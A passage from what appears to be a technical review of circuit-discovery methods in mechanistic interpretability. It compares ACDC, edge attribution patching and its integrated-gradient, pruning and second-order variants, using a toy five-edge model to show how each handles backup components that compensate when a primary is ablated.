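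The outcome changes if the search removes whole components instead of edges and tests the primary first. Under the same rule with τ = 0.5, ablating the primary lowers the output by only 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the search removes it. The backup is now the only source of output. Ablating it lowers the output from 0.7 to 0, a drop that exceeds the threshold, so the search keeps the backup.

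The resulting circuit contains only the backup. It reproduces 70 percent of the output, but the backup contributes nothing in the intact model, so the circuit doesn't show how the model normally works.

| Tested first | Threshold | Circuit returned | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| backup | up to 1.0 | primary | 1 |
| primary | up to 0.3 | primary | 1 |
| primary | above 0.3, up to 0.7 | backup | 0.7 |
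| primary | above 0.7 | nothing | 0 |

Neither testing order returns both components at any positive threshold. When the search tests the primary first, it measures compensation, because it scores the backup at 0.7 instead of 0. But by then it has discarded the component that the backup compensates for. A researcher would have to measure the backup both with and without the primary to learn that it is a backup, and ACDC measures each component only once. With five edges, there are 32 possible combinations of removed and remaining edges, and a full run tests five of them. With 32,000 edges, the share tested is close to zero.

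### Why ACDC works backwards

A backup that responds to the primary comes later in the model, so a search that starts at the output reaches the backup first. The primary is still intact at that point and the backup is dormant, so the search removes the backup. The primary then has no substitute when the search tests it.

Testing edges also gives some protection against compensation. Cutting primary→output leaves the backup's input unchanged, so the backup stays at 0 and the edge scores 1.0 whichever of the two output edges is tested first. But testing edges is not enough by itself. If the search ran forwards from the input with τ = 0.5, it would test input→primary first, remove it because it scores only 0.3, and end up with the path from the input through the backup to the output.

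Working backwards can also fail if the backup contributes enough in the intact model for ACDC to keep its edge to the output. Suppose the backup in the five-edge model always adds 0.4 when the signal is present, on top of its usual response. The full model's output is then 1.4. With τ = 0.35, ACDC keeps backup→output because removing it lowers the output by 0.4, and it also keeps primary→output, primary→backup and input→backup. When it tests input→primary last, the primary falls to 0 and the backup rises from 0.4 to 1.1. The output drops by only 0.3, so ACDC removes the edge. The primary then receives no signal and the backup replaces it, even though the search visited the nodes in the recommended order.

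Nor does any order remove the compensation that comes from the final LayerNorm, which is not a node in the graph that ACDC prunes.

When two redundant paths run in parallel and neither reads the other, "later first" gives no reason to prefer one of them. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer to test this case. Two attention heads each output 1, and the MLP combines their outputs x and y as

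1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

The result is a logical OR: it is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. ACDC tests one head, finds that removing it doesn't change the result, and removes it. Removing the other head would now change the result, so ACDC keeps it. Both heads do the same work, and only the order of the tests determines which one appears in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues say this toy problem has many easy fixes, but they thought it more important to explain real language models, where it is less clear which fixes would help.

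The order within a layer mattered in a trained model as well. On a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they visited each layer's heads in increasing numerical order. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so there is no reason to expect the same order to work best elsewhere. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated ACDC runs return different circuits that work about equally well, which redundant paths may also explain.

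### What kind of minimal circuit a greedy search finds

ACDC is a greedy algorithm. It makes each removal that looks acceptable at the time and never reconsiders it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a search can guarantee. They assume a fixed yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful to the full model and distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, all of which must pass the test.

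- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one element whose removal makes the circuit fail.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single element makes it fail.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of elements makes it fail.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the smallest number of elements of all faithful circuits.

The guarantee for a greedy search depends on whether faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding elements to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If it is, a single pass through all the elements ends in a subset-minimal circuit. If it isn't, Hadad and colleagues prove only that the pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no more elements can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests may then grow with the square of the number of elements.

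Compensation is one reason faithfulness may not be monotonic. A circuit in the five-edge model counts as faithful here if its output is within 0.5 of the full model's. The circuit with only input→primary and primary→output is faithful, with an output of 1. Adding input→backup and backup→output makes it unfaithful. The backup now receives the signal, but the missing edge primary→backup supplies the corrupted value 0, so the backup adds 0.7 and the output rises to 1.7. Adding primary→backup makes the circuit faithful again because the primary can then keep the backup inactive.

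The same model shows why a second pass can help. If a search tests primary→backup first, it keeps the edge, because removing it would raise the output to 1.7. It then removes backup→output and input→backup. Now primary→backup no longer affects the output, but only a second pass would return to it and remove it. ACDC's backwards order avoids leaving this particular edge behind.

Repeated passes still test only one removal at a time, so they can keep a pair of components that cancel each other out, even when the circuit needs neither. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three units that compute max(0, x), max(0, x) and x, where the output is the first minus the second plus the third. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals x. Removing any one unit changes the output, so the greedy search keeps all three. But the first two cancel out, so removing both together would leave the output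 unchanged.

ACDC's own rule gives a weaker guarantee than this fixed test because it limits only the latest increase in divergence. When the component search tests the primary first with τ = 0.8, removing the primary raises divergence by 0.3, and removing the other component raises it by another 0.7. Both increases are below τ, so ACDC removes both components and returns an empty circuit with a divergence of 1.0. A fixed tolerance of 0.8 would have prevented the second removal.

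Even the strongest kind of minimality does not distinguish a primary component from its backup. At the level of whole components and with a tolerance of 0.5, faithfulness in the five-edge model is monotonic, so a greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The primary alone and the backup alone are both subset-minimal. They are also cardinally minimal, since each has one component and the empty circuit fails. The circuit that contains both is not minimal in this sense, although it would pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test, in which a component passes if it matters after other components have been removed. A researcher who wants to include backups therefore has to give up the usual preference for the smallest faithful circuit.

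Hadad and colleagues also propose a search for blocking sets, which are groups of elements whose joint removal makes the model unfaithful. The search then chooses the smallest circuit that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the five-edge model, the primary and the backup form a blocking set because the model stays faithful when either one is removed, but not when both are. The list of blocking sets therefore records the redundancy, even though the final circuit again includes only one of the two. The number of groups grows steeply with their size, and Hadad and colleagues stopped at groups of three in their experiments on small image-recognition networks.

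## Edge attribution patching: a gradient taken before anything is ablated

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only three passes through the model to estimate the effect of noising each edge, however many edges there are. It uses a gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a very small change in the intact model. EAP removes nothing while scoring edges, so a backup component that responds only to a large disruption cannot influence the scores.

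The method goes back to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which replaced activation patching with a linear approximation. In 2023, Syed and colleagues built a circuit search that scores edges with this approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still describes such scores as a standard tool for locating behaviour in a model.

### Deriving the score

The quantity to estimate is the change in the measure L when an edge E takes its corrupted value instead of its clean one. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

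L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) ≈ L(x_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that the edge carries on the clean and corrupted prompts, the dot is a dot product, and ∂L/∂e is the gradient on the clean prompt. The formula assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate as the edge's value moves from e_clean to e_corr.

The model would still need a separate gradient for each of its 32,000 edges if the residual stream did not offer a shortcut. Because a component's input is a sum, a small change in any incoming edge changes that input by the same amount. All the edges into a component therefore share one gradient, the gradient at the component's input. For an edge from a parent u to a child v, the predicted change is

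(z′_u − z_u) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where z_u is the parent's output on the clean prompt and z′_u its output on the corrupted one. The search then has five steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run one backward pass from L on the clean prompt, which gives the gradient at every component's input.
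4. Multiply each parent's change in output by each child's gradient, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.
5. Sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

The number k has the same role as the threshold τ in ACDC. Sorting by absolute score keeps edges that support the behaviour and edges that work against it, such as those of the negative name movers.

EAP cannot use KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. The divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score zero. The five-edge model has the same problem if we measure the squared distance (y − 1)² instead of y, because the derivative 2(y − 1) is zero when y is 1. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using each task's own metric, such as the logit difference.

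### The comparison with ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, treating the circuits people had found by hand as correct. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on IOI and Greater-Than, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on docstrings. EAP's better results surprised them, since it only approximates the kind of measurement ACDC makes. But an older pruning method had already beaten ACDC on IOI with the logit difference. That method multiplies each component's change in activation by a gradient, which Conmy and colleagues note is attribution patching except for the sign.

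EAP won the comparison even though its scores approximated the exact effects poorly. On the docstring task, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects, and the slope of the fitted line suggests that EAP typically overestimated an effect by a factor of about two. For the edges with the worst estimates, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and found that the effect changed nonlinearly, whereas EAP assumes a linear change. These edges all started at the model's embeddings, and the researchers suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

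The reference circuit for IOI again includes the backup heads, so a search scores worse if it leaves them out. Conmy and colleagues converted Wang and colleagues' diagram of all 26 heads into a list of 1,041 edges by linking every head in a group to every head in each connected group. The eight backups are the largest group, so they add many edges to the list. A method that gives a dormant backup's edges a score of 0 ties them with thousands of irrelevant edges, and they count as misses on the ROC curve until the search accepts those irrelevant edges too.

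EAP still found most of the backups. The IOI network that Syed and colleagues show for a threshold of 0.077 contains six of the eight (9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 and 11.2), along with all three name movers and both negative heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a different method that also scores the intact model, and its first round picked out 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10. So several of the real backups are partly active before any ablation, and a score computed on the intact model can find a component through that activity.

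EAP cannot identify a component as a backup. The EAP network includes heads such as 9.8 and 10.3, which are not in the published circuit, but the scores don't show which heads would take over if the name movers were ablated. Syed and colleagues also broke the scores down by role, but their breakdown has no category for backups. Ablating a name mover's edge is predicted to lower the logit difference by 0.09 on average, and ablating a negative name mover's edge is predicted to raise it by 0.31.

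Agreement with the reference circuit is also a weak test because a circuit can contain most of the reference components and still be unfaithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90 percent of the components found by hand. Its faithfulness was 0 percent, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 100 is its performance on clean ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also warns against judging search methods by how well they recover published circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, still checks its versions of EAP, ACDC and four other methods against a list of IOI heads that includes the backup heads.

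### EAP on the five-edge model

The table lists EAP's scores as predicted drops in the output y, so a positive score means that removing the edge should lower y. The measured drops come from noising one edge at a time.

| Edge | Parent's clean minus corrupted output | Gradient at the child's input | Predicted drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input→primary | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| input→backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
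| primary→backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| primary→output | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| backup→output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradually weakening the signal on input→primary shows how the error on that edge arises. As the signal falls from 1 to 0.5, so does the output. Below 0.5, the backup adds 1.4 for each further unit of signal lost, so the output rises, reaching 0.7 when the signal reaches 0. EAP extends the initial slope to a signal of 0 and predicts an output of 0.

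All three edges that touch the backup score 0, but for different reasons.

The edges input→backup and primary→backup score 0 because the backup's response is flat at the clean point. On the clean prompt, the primary's output p is 1, well above the backup's threshold of 0.5, so a small change in either of the backup's inputs has no effect. The gradient with respect to p would be −1.4 at p = 0.4, but EAP takes it at p = 1, where it is 0.

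Edge attribution patching gives the edge backup→output a score of 0 because the backup outputs 0 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. The score is the change in the backup's output times the gradient, so a more accurate gradient would not help. The gradient is already 1, as large as that of primary→output.

**Each score describes removing one edge from an otherwise intact model.** Exact single-edge ablation has this limitation too. The variant from the ACDC section, in which the backup always adds 0.4 to its usual response when the signal is present, shows the limitation on its own. EAP gives backup→output a score of 0.4, which exactly matches the measured drop in the intact model. After the primary is removed, though, the backup supplies 1.1, so cutting the same edge causes a drop of 1.1, which is 0.7 more than the score.

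The flat response depends on the shape of the backup, and EAP makes no such error if compensation is linear, as Ahmad and colleagues argue it is in trained models. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a later component subtracts 70 percent of what an early one adds. The gradient through the early component is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which matches its measured effect. EAP also correctly predicts a drop of −0.7 for the later component's edge to the output. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most compensation, first-order scores miss less of it than the five-edge model suggests.

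### An error that favours the primary

EAP mistakenly scores the input→primary edge at 1.0 instead of 0.3 because it leaves out the compensation. But 1.0 is arguably more useful to a researcher who wants to know how the intact model produces its answer, since all of the output passes through that edge.

The difference can change which circuit a search returns. Suppose we keep the two edges with the highest absolute scores. With EAP scores, these are input→primary and primary→output, and the circuit outputs 1, like the full model. With the measured drops that EAP approximates, they are primary→output (1.0) and primary→backup (−0.7). That circuit outputs 0 because the primary receives no signal, so EAP gives the better circuit in this example.

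EAP loses this advantage when compensation is linear, because it then gives the primary the reduced score too. The advantage also doesn't appear on IOI, the best-known real case, where Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact single-edge effects were much more faithful than those built from EAP scores. Their search also avoids the failure just described, because it starts from the output and at each step adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. With the drops measured in the five-edge model, it would choose primary→output and then input→primary, despite the low score of input→primary, because primary→backup leads to a component that is not in the circuit.

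### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient between the two prompts

A flat gradient at the clean point is an old problem in the attribution of predictions to input words or pixels, and the usual remedy there is integrated gradients. Instead of taking one gradient, the method averages the gradients at points along a straight line between a baseline input and the real one. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. In their version, the model runs on blends of the corrupted and clean prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that encode the input), and the score of an edge from u to v is

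(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v), summed over k = 1, …, m

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and m is the number of steps. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP, and found that three would probably have been enough. Because most of the gradients come from points where the output differs from the clean one, EAP-IG can also use KL divergence.

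In the five-edge model, blending the prompts means raising s from 0 to 1. The primary's output p equals s throughout, so the backup is active for the first half of the path. The gradient at the backup's input from the primary is −1.4s over that half, which integrates to −0.175 from s = 0 to 0.5. The gradient at its input from the signal is 1.4(0.5 − s), which integrates to 0.175. The gradient for input→primary combines the primary's direct effect with its effect through the backup, so the edge's score is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825.

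These values assume a continuous average. Five steps give −0.168, 0.112 and 0.832. Two steps, at s = 0.5 and s = 1, miss the range where the backup is active and so give the same scores as EAP.

EAP-IG therefore gives both edges into the backup a non-zero score, but the scores are far from the measured drops of −0.7 for primary→backup and 0.3 for input→primary. This is because blending the prompts weakens the signal to the primary and the backup together, so EAP-IG averages over states that no ablation of the primary would create. The backup responds only when it receives the signal, so its output along this path never exceeds 0.0875. Ablating the primary removes p but leaves s at 1, which lets the backup produce 0.7.

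The edge backup→output still scores 0, because the backup's output is the same at both ends of the path. If the search keeps the four edges with the highest absolute scores, it includes both edges into the backup but not the one out of it. Hanna and colleagues' procedure then deletes components with no outgoing edge among those kept, including the backup. Their search from the output would add backup→output only when no higher-scoring edge was available, and a real model has thousands of edges with small non-zero scores.

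### Following the primary's own ablation

A variant by Marks and colleagues, which Hanna and colleagues also tested, blends a component's own output between its corrupted and clean values and leaves the prompt alone. For the primary, this means moving p from 0 to 1 while s stays at 1, exactly the states that a gradual ablation passes through. The slope of the output with respect to p is 1 when p is above 0.5. Below 0.5 it is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The average is

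0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3

This equals the measured effect of ablating the primary because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends. The method also divides the 0.3 correctly between the primary's two outgoing edges.

| Edge | Measured drop | EAP | EAP-IG | Path through the parent's own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input→primary | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
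| input→backup | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| primary→backup | −0.7 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.7 |
| primary→output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| backup→output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two edges that leave the input keep their EAP-IG scores because changing the input still weakens both signals at once. For backup→output, the path runs from 0 to 0, so the score is 0. This is again the correct effect of removing the backup from the intact model. Even an exact integral along the right path can only recover the effect of a single ablation, which is zero for a dormant backup.

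This exactness requires handling each layer separately, because changing one layer's output alters what the next one computes. The number of passes therefore grows with the depth of the model. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, however, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from this variant were only about as faithful as those from EAP-IG. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, without any intermediate points, matched EAP-IG on five of the six.

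### How well EAP-IG works on GPT-2 small

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges, so the clean-up removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Its larger circuits were completely unfaithful until the search kept 1,000 edges.

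On IOI, averaging the gradients did not help much when the metric was the logit difference. EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact single-edge scores quickly produced circuits above 0.8. With KL divergence, EAP-IG avoided most of this gap. Compensation may contribute to the gap, but Hanna and colleagues did not test for it, and the five-edge model gives no reason to expect it, since EAP finds a perfectly faithful circuit there.

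EAP-IG had an advantage over EAP mainly among the 50 or so highest-scoring edges, which matter most for faithfulness and never include a dormant backup. Its improvement on other tasks does not come from better estimates of each edge's effect, since its errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's and both were large. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP came closer to the exact ranking of all edges.

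In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace false negatives in attribution patching to saturated attention and effects that cancel out, and correct for each.

### Edge Pruning: scoring all the edges together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, object that EAP scores each edge without regard to which other edges are present. They also fault ACDC for failing to capture how edges interact. Their alternative, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the masks at once. A mask of 1 passes on the parent's current output, 0 passes on its corrupted value, and anything in between passes on a mixture:

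input to v = Σ [mask × z_u + (1 − mask) × z′_u], summed over all parents u

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce both the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one and the number of edges still in use. A second set of masks can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges together, which speeds up the search. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1 and returns the edges whose masks are 1.

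When every mask is 1, the derivative of the output with respect to an edge's mask equals that edge's predicted drop under EAP. Unlike EAP, Edge Pruning recomputes the derivatives after every small change to the masks, when other edges have already weakened. In the five-edge model, the derivative for backup→output starts at 0. If the mask on input→primary falls to 0.2 while the others stay at 1, the primary outputs 0.2, the backup outputs 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the derivative becomes 0.42. The optimisation can therefore respond to a backup that EAP would miss.

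Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using circuits that left out 96.6 percent of the edges. Lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

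With few examples, EAP is by far the fastest method, but its circuit is by far the least faithful. The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which optimises the divergence reported in the table, while EAP cannot use it. The methods were closer on IOI prompts from a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time and using linear approximations are good enough for such simple tasks. Edge Pruning needs more GPU memory, but they ran it on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small.

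Keeping a dormant backup still does not improve the result of a joint search. In the five-edge model, the best small circuit has two edges, input→primary and primary→output, and matches the full model exactly. The path through the backup also has two edges but outputs only 0.7, so the method should select the primary regardless of the order in which the masks change. Adding the backup to the primary's path would use more edges without improving the match. Edge Pruning accounts for how the edges in a circuit depend on each other, but its objective compares that circuit only with the intact model, where the backup contributes nothing.

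## Corrected gradient scores: AtP*, GIM and second-order terms

EAP-IG averages several ordinary gradients. Other researchers have tried to correct the gradient itself, either by replacing the steps where a linear estimate tends to fail or by adding a term for curvature. These corrections make many scores more accurate, and some address compensation directly. But the corrected methods still score each component in the intact model, where a dormant backup contributes nothing.

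### AtP* and saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components by estimated effect, then measure the highest-ranked ones exactly with activation patching. The second step reveals overestimates, but it may never test a component with a very low estimate. Their improved method, AtP*, therefore targets false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a small estimate.

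Attention is one source of false negatives. The softmax function turns a head's attention scores, which measure how well its query matches each key, into weights that sum to 1. If one position already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the query hardly changes the weights. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's, so its weight is 0.9975. If the corrupted query makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

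The query-key fix in AtP* recomputes the softmax with the corrupted query or key and multiplies the exact change in attention weights by the gradient at those weights, so only the rest of the model is approximated linearly. The whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes, partly because changing one key leaves the proportions among the other positions' weights unchanged, which allows a shortcut.

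### Effects that cancel out

False negatives can also occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they can when later components compensate for it. Suppose corrupting a component changes the output by −1.00 directly and by +0.95 through later components, for a total of −0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5 percent, giving +0.9975, the estimated total is −0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

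Kramár and colleagues address this with a procedure called GradDrop:

1. Run the backward pass with the gradient through one layer set to zero, which is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value.
2. Compute the attribution score of every component from this altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. Average the absolute values of each component's L scores and multiply by L/(L−1).

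The last factor corrects for the pass that blocks the component's own layer, where its score is always 0. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.0025. The final score is (1.00 + 0.025)/11, or about 0.093. This is almost twice the true size of 0.05, but the component no longer looks negligible. The method needs L backward passes instead of one, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results.

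Kramár and colleagues tested both fixes on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts asking which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. The query-key fix produced most of the improvement among attention components. Among MLP neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. Of the three such neurons they highlight, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

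This kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend the full method mainly for single pairs of prompts.

### What AtP* does with a backup

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true effect as the result of ablating it while leaving the rest of the model intact, so compensation already reduces the value they are trying to estimate. They acknowledge this and expect GradDrop to help, because one of its passes blocks the compensating layer.

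GradDrop helps if the compensation appears in the gradient. In Rushing and Nanda's example, where a later component subtracts 70 percent of what an early one adds, ordinary attribution patching gives the early component a score of 0.3. In a two-layer version, GradDrop gives it 1.0, its full direct effect. In the five-edge model, the gradient through the backup is already 0, so blocking the backup's layer changes nothing. The primary scores 1.0 and the backup 0, with or without GradDrop.

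For edges, Kramár and colleagues omit GradDrop because an edge search can already reveal the cancelling routes separately. They keep the query-key fix and add a similar one that recomputes an MLP's nonlinear step exactly. If we treat the invented backup as an MLP, recomputing its output at p = 0 gives 0.7, so primary→backup gets its correct score of −0.7. A gradient method can therefore detect that a dormant backup would respond, but backup→output still scores 0, as it does with EAP-IG.

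AtP* also checks for remaining false negatives by ablating several components at once. It corrupts random subsets, including each component with probability q, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. In the five-edge model, adding the backup to a subset makes a difference only if the subset also contains the primary, in which case the drop rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The backup's estimated effect is therefore 0.7q, or 0.021 at q = 0.03, the larger of the two values that Kramár and colleagues tried in their main comparison. They treat such interactions as a bias in the estimate and prefer a small q to limit it, but a small q also makes the backup nearly undetectable.

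### GIM: compensation inside an attention head

An attention head can also compensate for changes to its own attention scores. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions that both hold the value 1 and ignores a third that holds 0. The head outputs 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, the softmax moves that position's weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores.

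The gradient misses the importance of these scores as well. For the score a_j at position j, it is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × (g_j − Σ s_k g_k), summed over all positions k

where z is the output logit, s_j is the attention weight at position j, and g_j is the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. The sum is the average of g over the positions the head attends to. If those positions all hold similar information, g_j is close to this average and the gradient is close to 0. Earlier components that shape the query or the keys then score too low as well.

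GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three places:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads attention more evenly.
- It treats the scaling factor in LayerNorm as a constant, which removes LayerNorm's compensation from the gradient.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values.

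If the three positions in the example have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the temperature raises the third position's weight from 0.9 to 6.3 percent. The difference in brackets for the first position grows by the same factor, about seven.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six text-classification and question-answering datasets. In one test they removed the highest-scoring input tokens first, which should damage the output. In another they removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should not. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens GIM scored highest lowered the output by 62 percent on average, compared with 39 percent for ordinary gradient scores. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens lowered it by 26 percent with GIM and 56 percent with ordinary gradient scores. When they scored internal representations,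 GIM clearly beat attribution patching and integrated gradients in early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers.

These gains may not come from GIM's correction for compensation. Edin and colleagues point out that raising the temperature also changes the gradient in other ways. On one small Qwen model, the higher temperature sometimes made the scores less faithful, and they could not explain why.

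### Should a backup get any credit?

Edin and colleagues also argue that two attention scores supporting the same answer should both get credit, but that a component that contributes only after an ablation should get none. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would have killed him, both are responsible, although removing one bullet would not have saved him. If Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, cancer would still not be a cause of his actual death.

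On this view, a dormant backup should score 0. The argument is convincing as an account of what produced the output in the intact model. But it doesn't establish which components belong in a complete circuit, because a complete circuit must also match the model after the primary is removed.

### Adding a second-order term

AtP* and GIM change particular steps of the calculation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang instead correct the estimate for the curvature of the whole network. They write the error of attribution patching as

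true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

δ is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation. The term δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The corrected estimate adds half of this term to the first-order score.

For example, suppose the output is a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 0. The true effect is −1. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts −2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which brings the estimate to −1.

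A full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the correction only needs the product Hδ. The method gets this product by differentiating the gradient a second time in the direction δ, which makes it about three times as expensive as ordinary attribution patching. The same calculation gives a reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

In the example, it is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5. Despite the name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components above a threshold. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of flagged components had errors that large.

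If the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. For a smooth enough function, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
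|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual prompts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. On Gemma, most of the error remained after five steps. Integrated gradients along each head's own path should be exact with enough steps, but with ten steps they did no better on Gemma (40.6).

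### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang also investigated whether the error arises at the patched component or later in the network. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's activation function with the curvature of the model's output as the neuron's input changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

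They conclude that most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch. Compensation is one such response, but the experiment does not separate it from other nonlinear effects in later layers.

Zhang and Wang also use this result to argue that AtP* and GIM are incomplete because they correct only local effects. Their direct comparisons are weaker evidence for this. In one test on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error for attention heads by 34 percent, while the second-order correction reduced it by 77 percent. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP*, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time.

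Zhang and Wang's results for GIM conflict. It was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but in the same Pythia-410M test it reduced the error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent. A poor result would be unsurprising, because GIM is designed to credit components whose individual ablation has little effect, while Zhang and Wang measure accuracy against the effects of individual ablations.

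### Head 4.11 in the name-completion circuit

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is the clearest example of a corrected score. On 50 IOI prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction also raised the overlap between the top 20 heads by estimated effect and the top 20 by true effect from 95 to 100 percent.

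Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head, though the label does not affect the scores. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of 4.11, which is an early head, whereas in the five-edge model it overestimates the effect of the primary because it misses the compensation. The correction of 4.11 is good evidence that curvature matters, but not that the method finds backups. The reference ranking comes from patching one head at a time in the intact model, so a method that matched it perfectly would still rank a dormant backup last.

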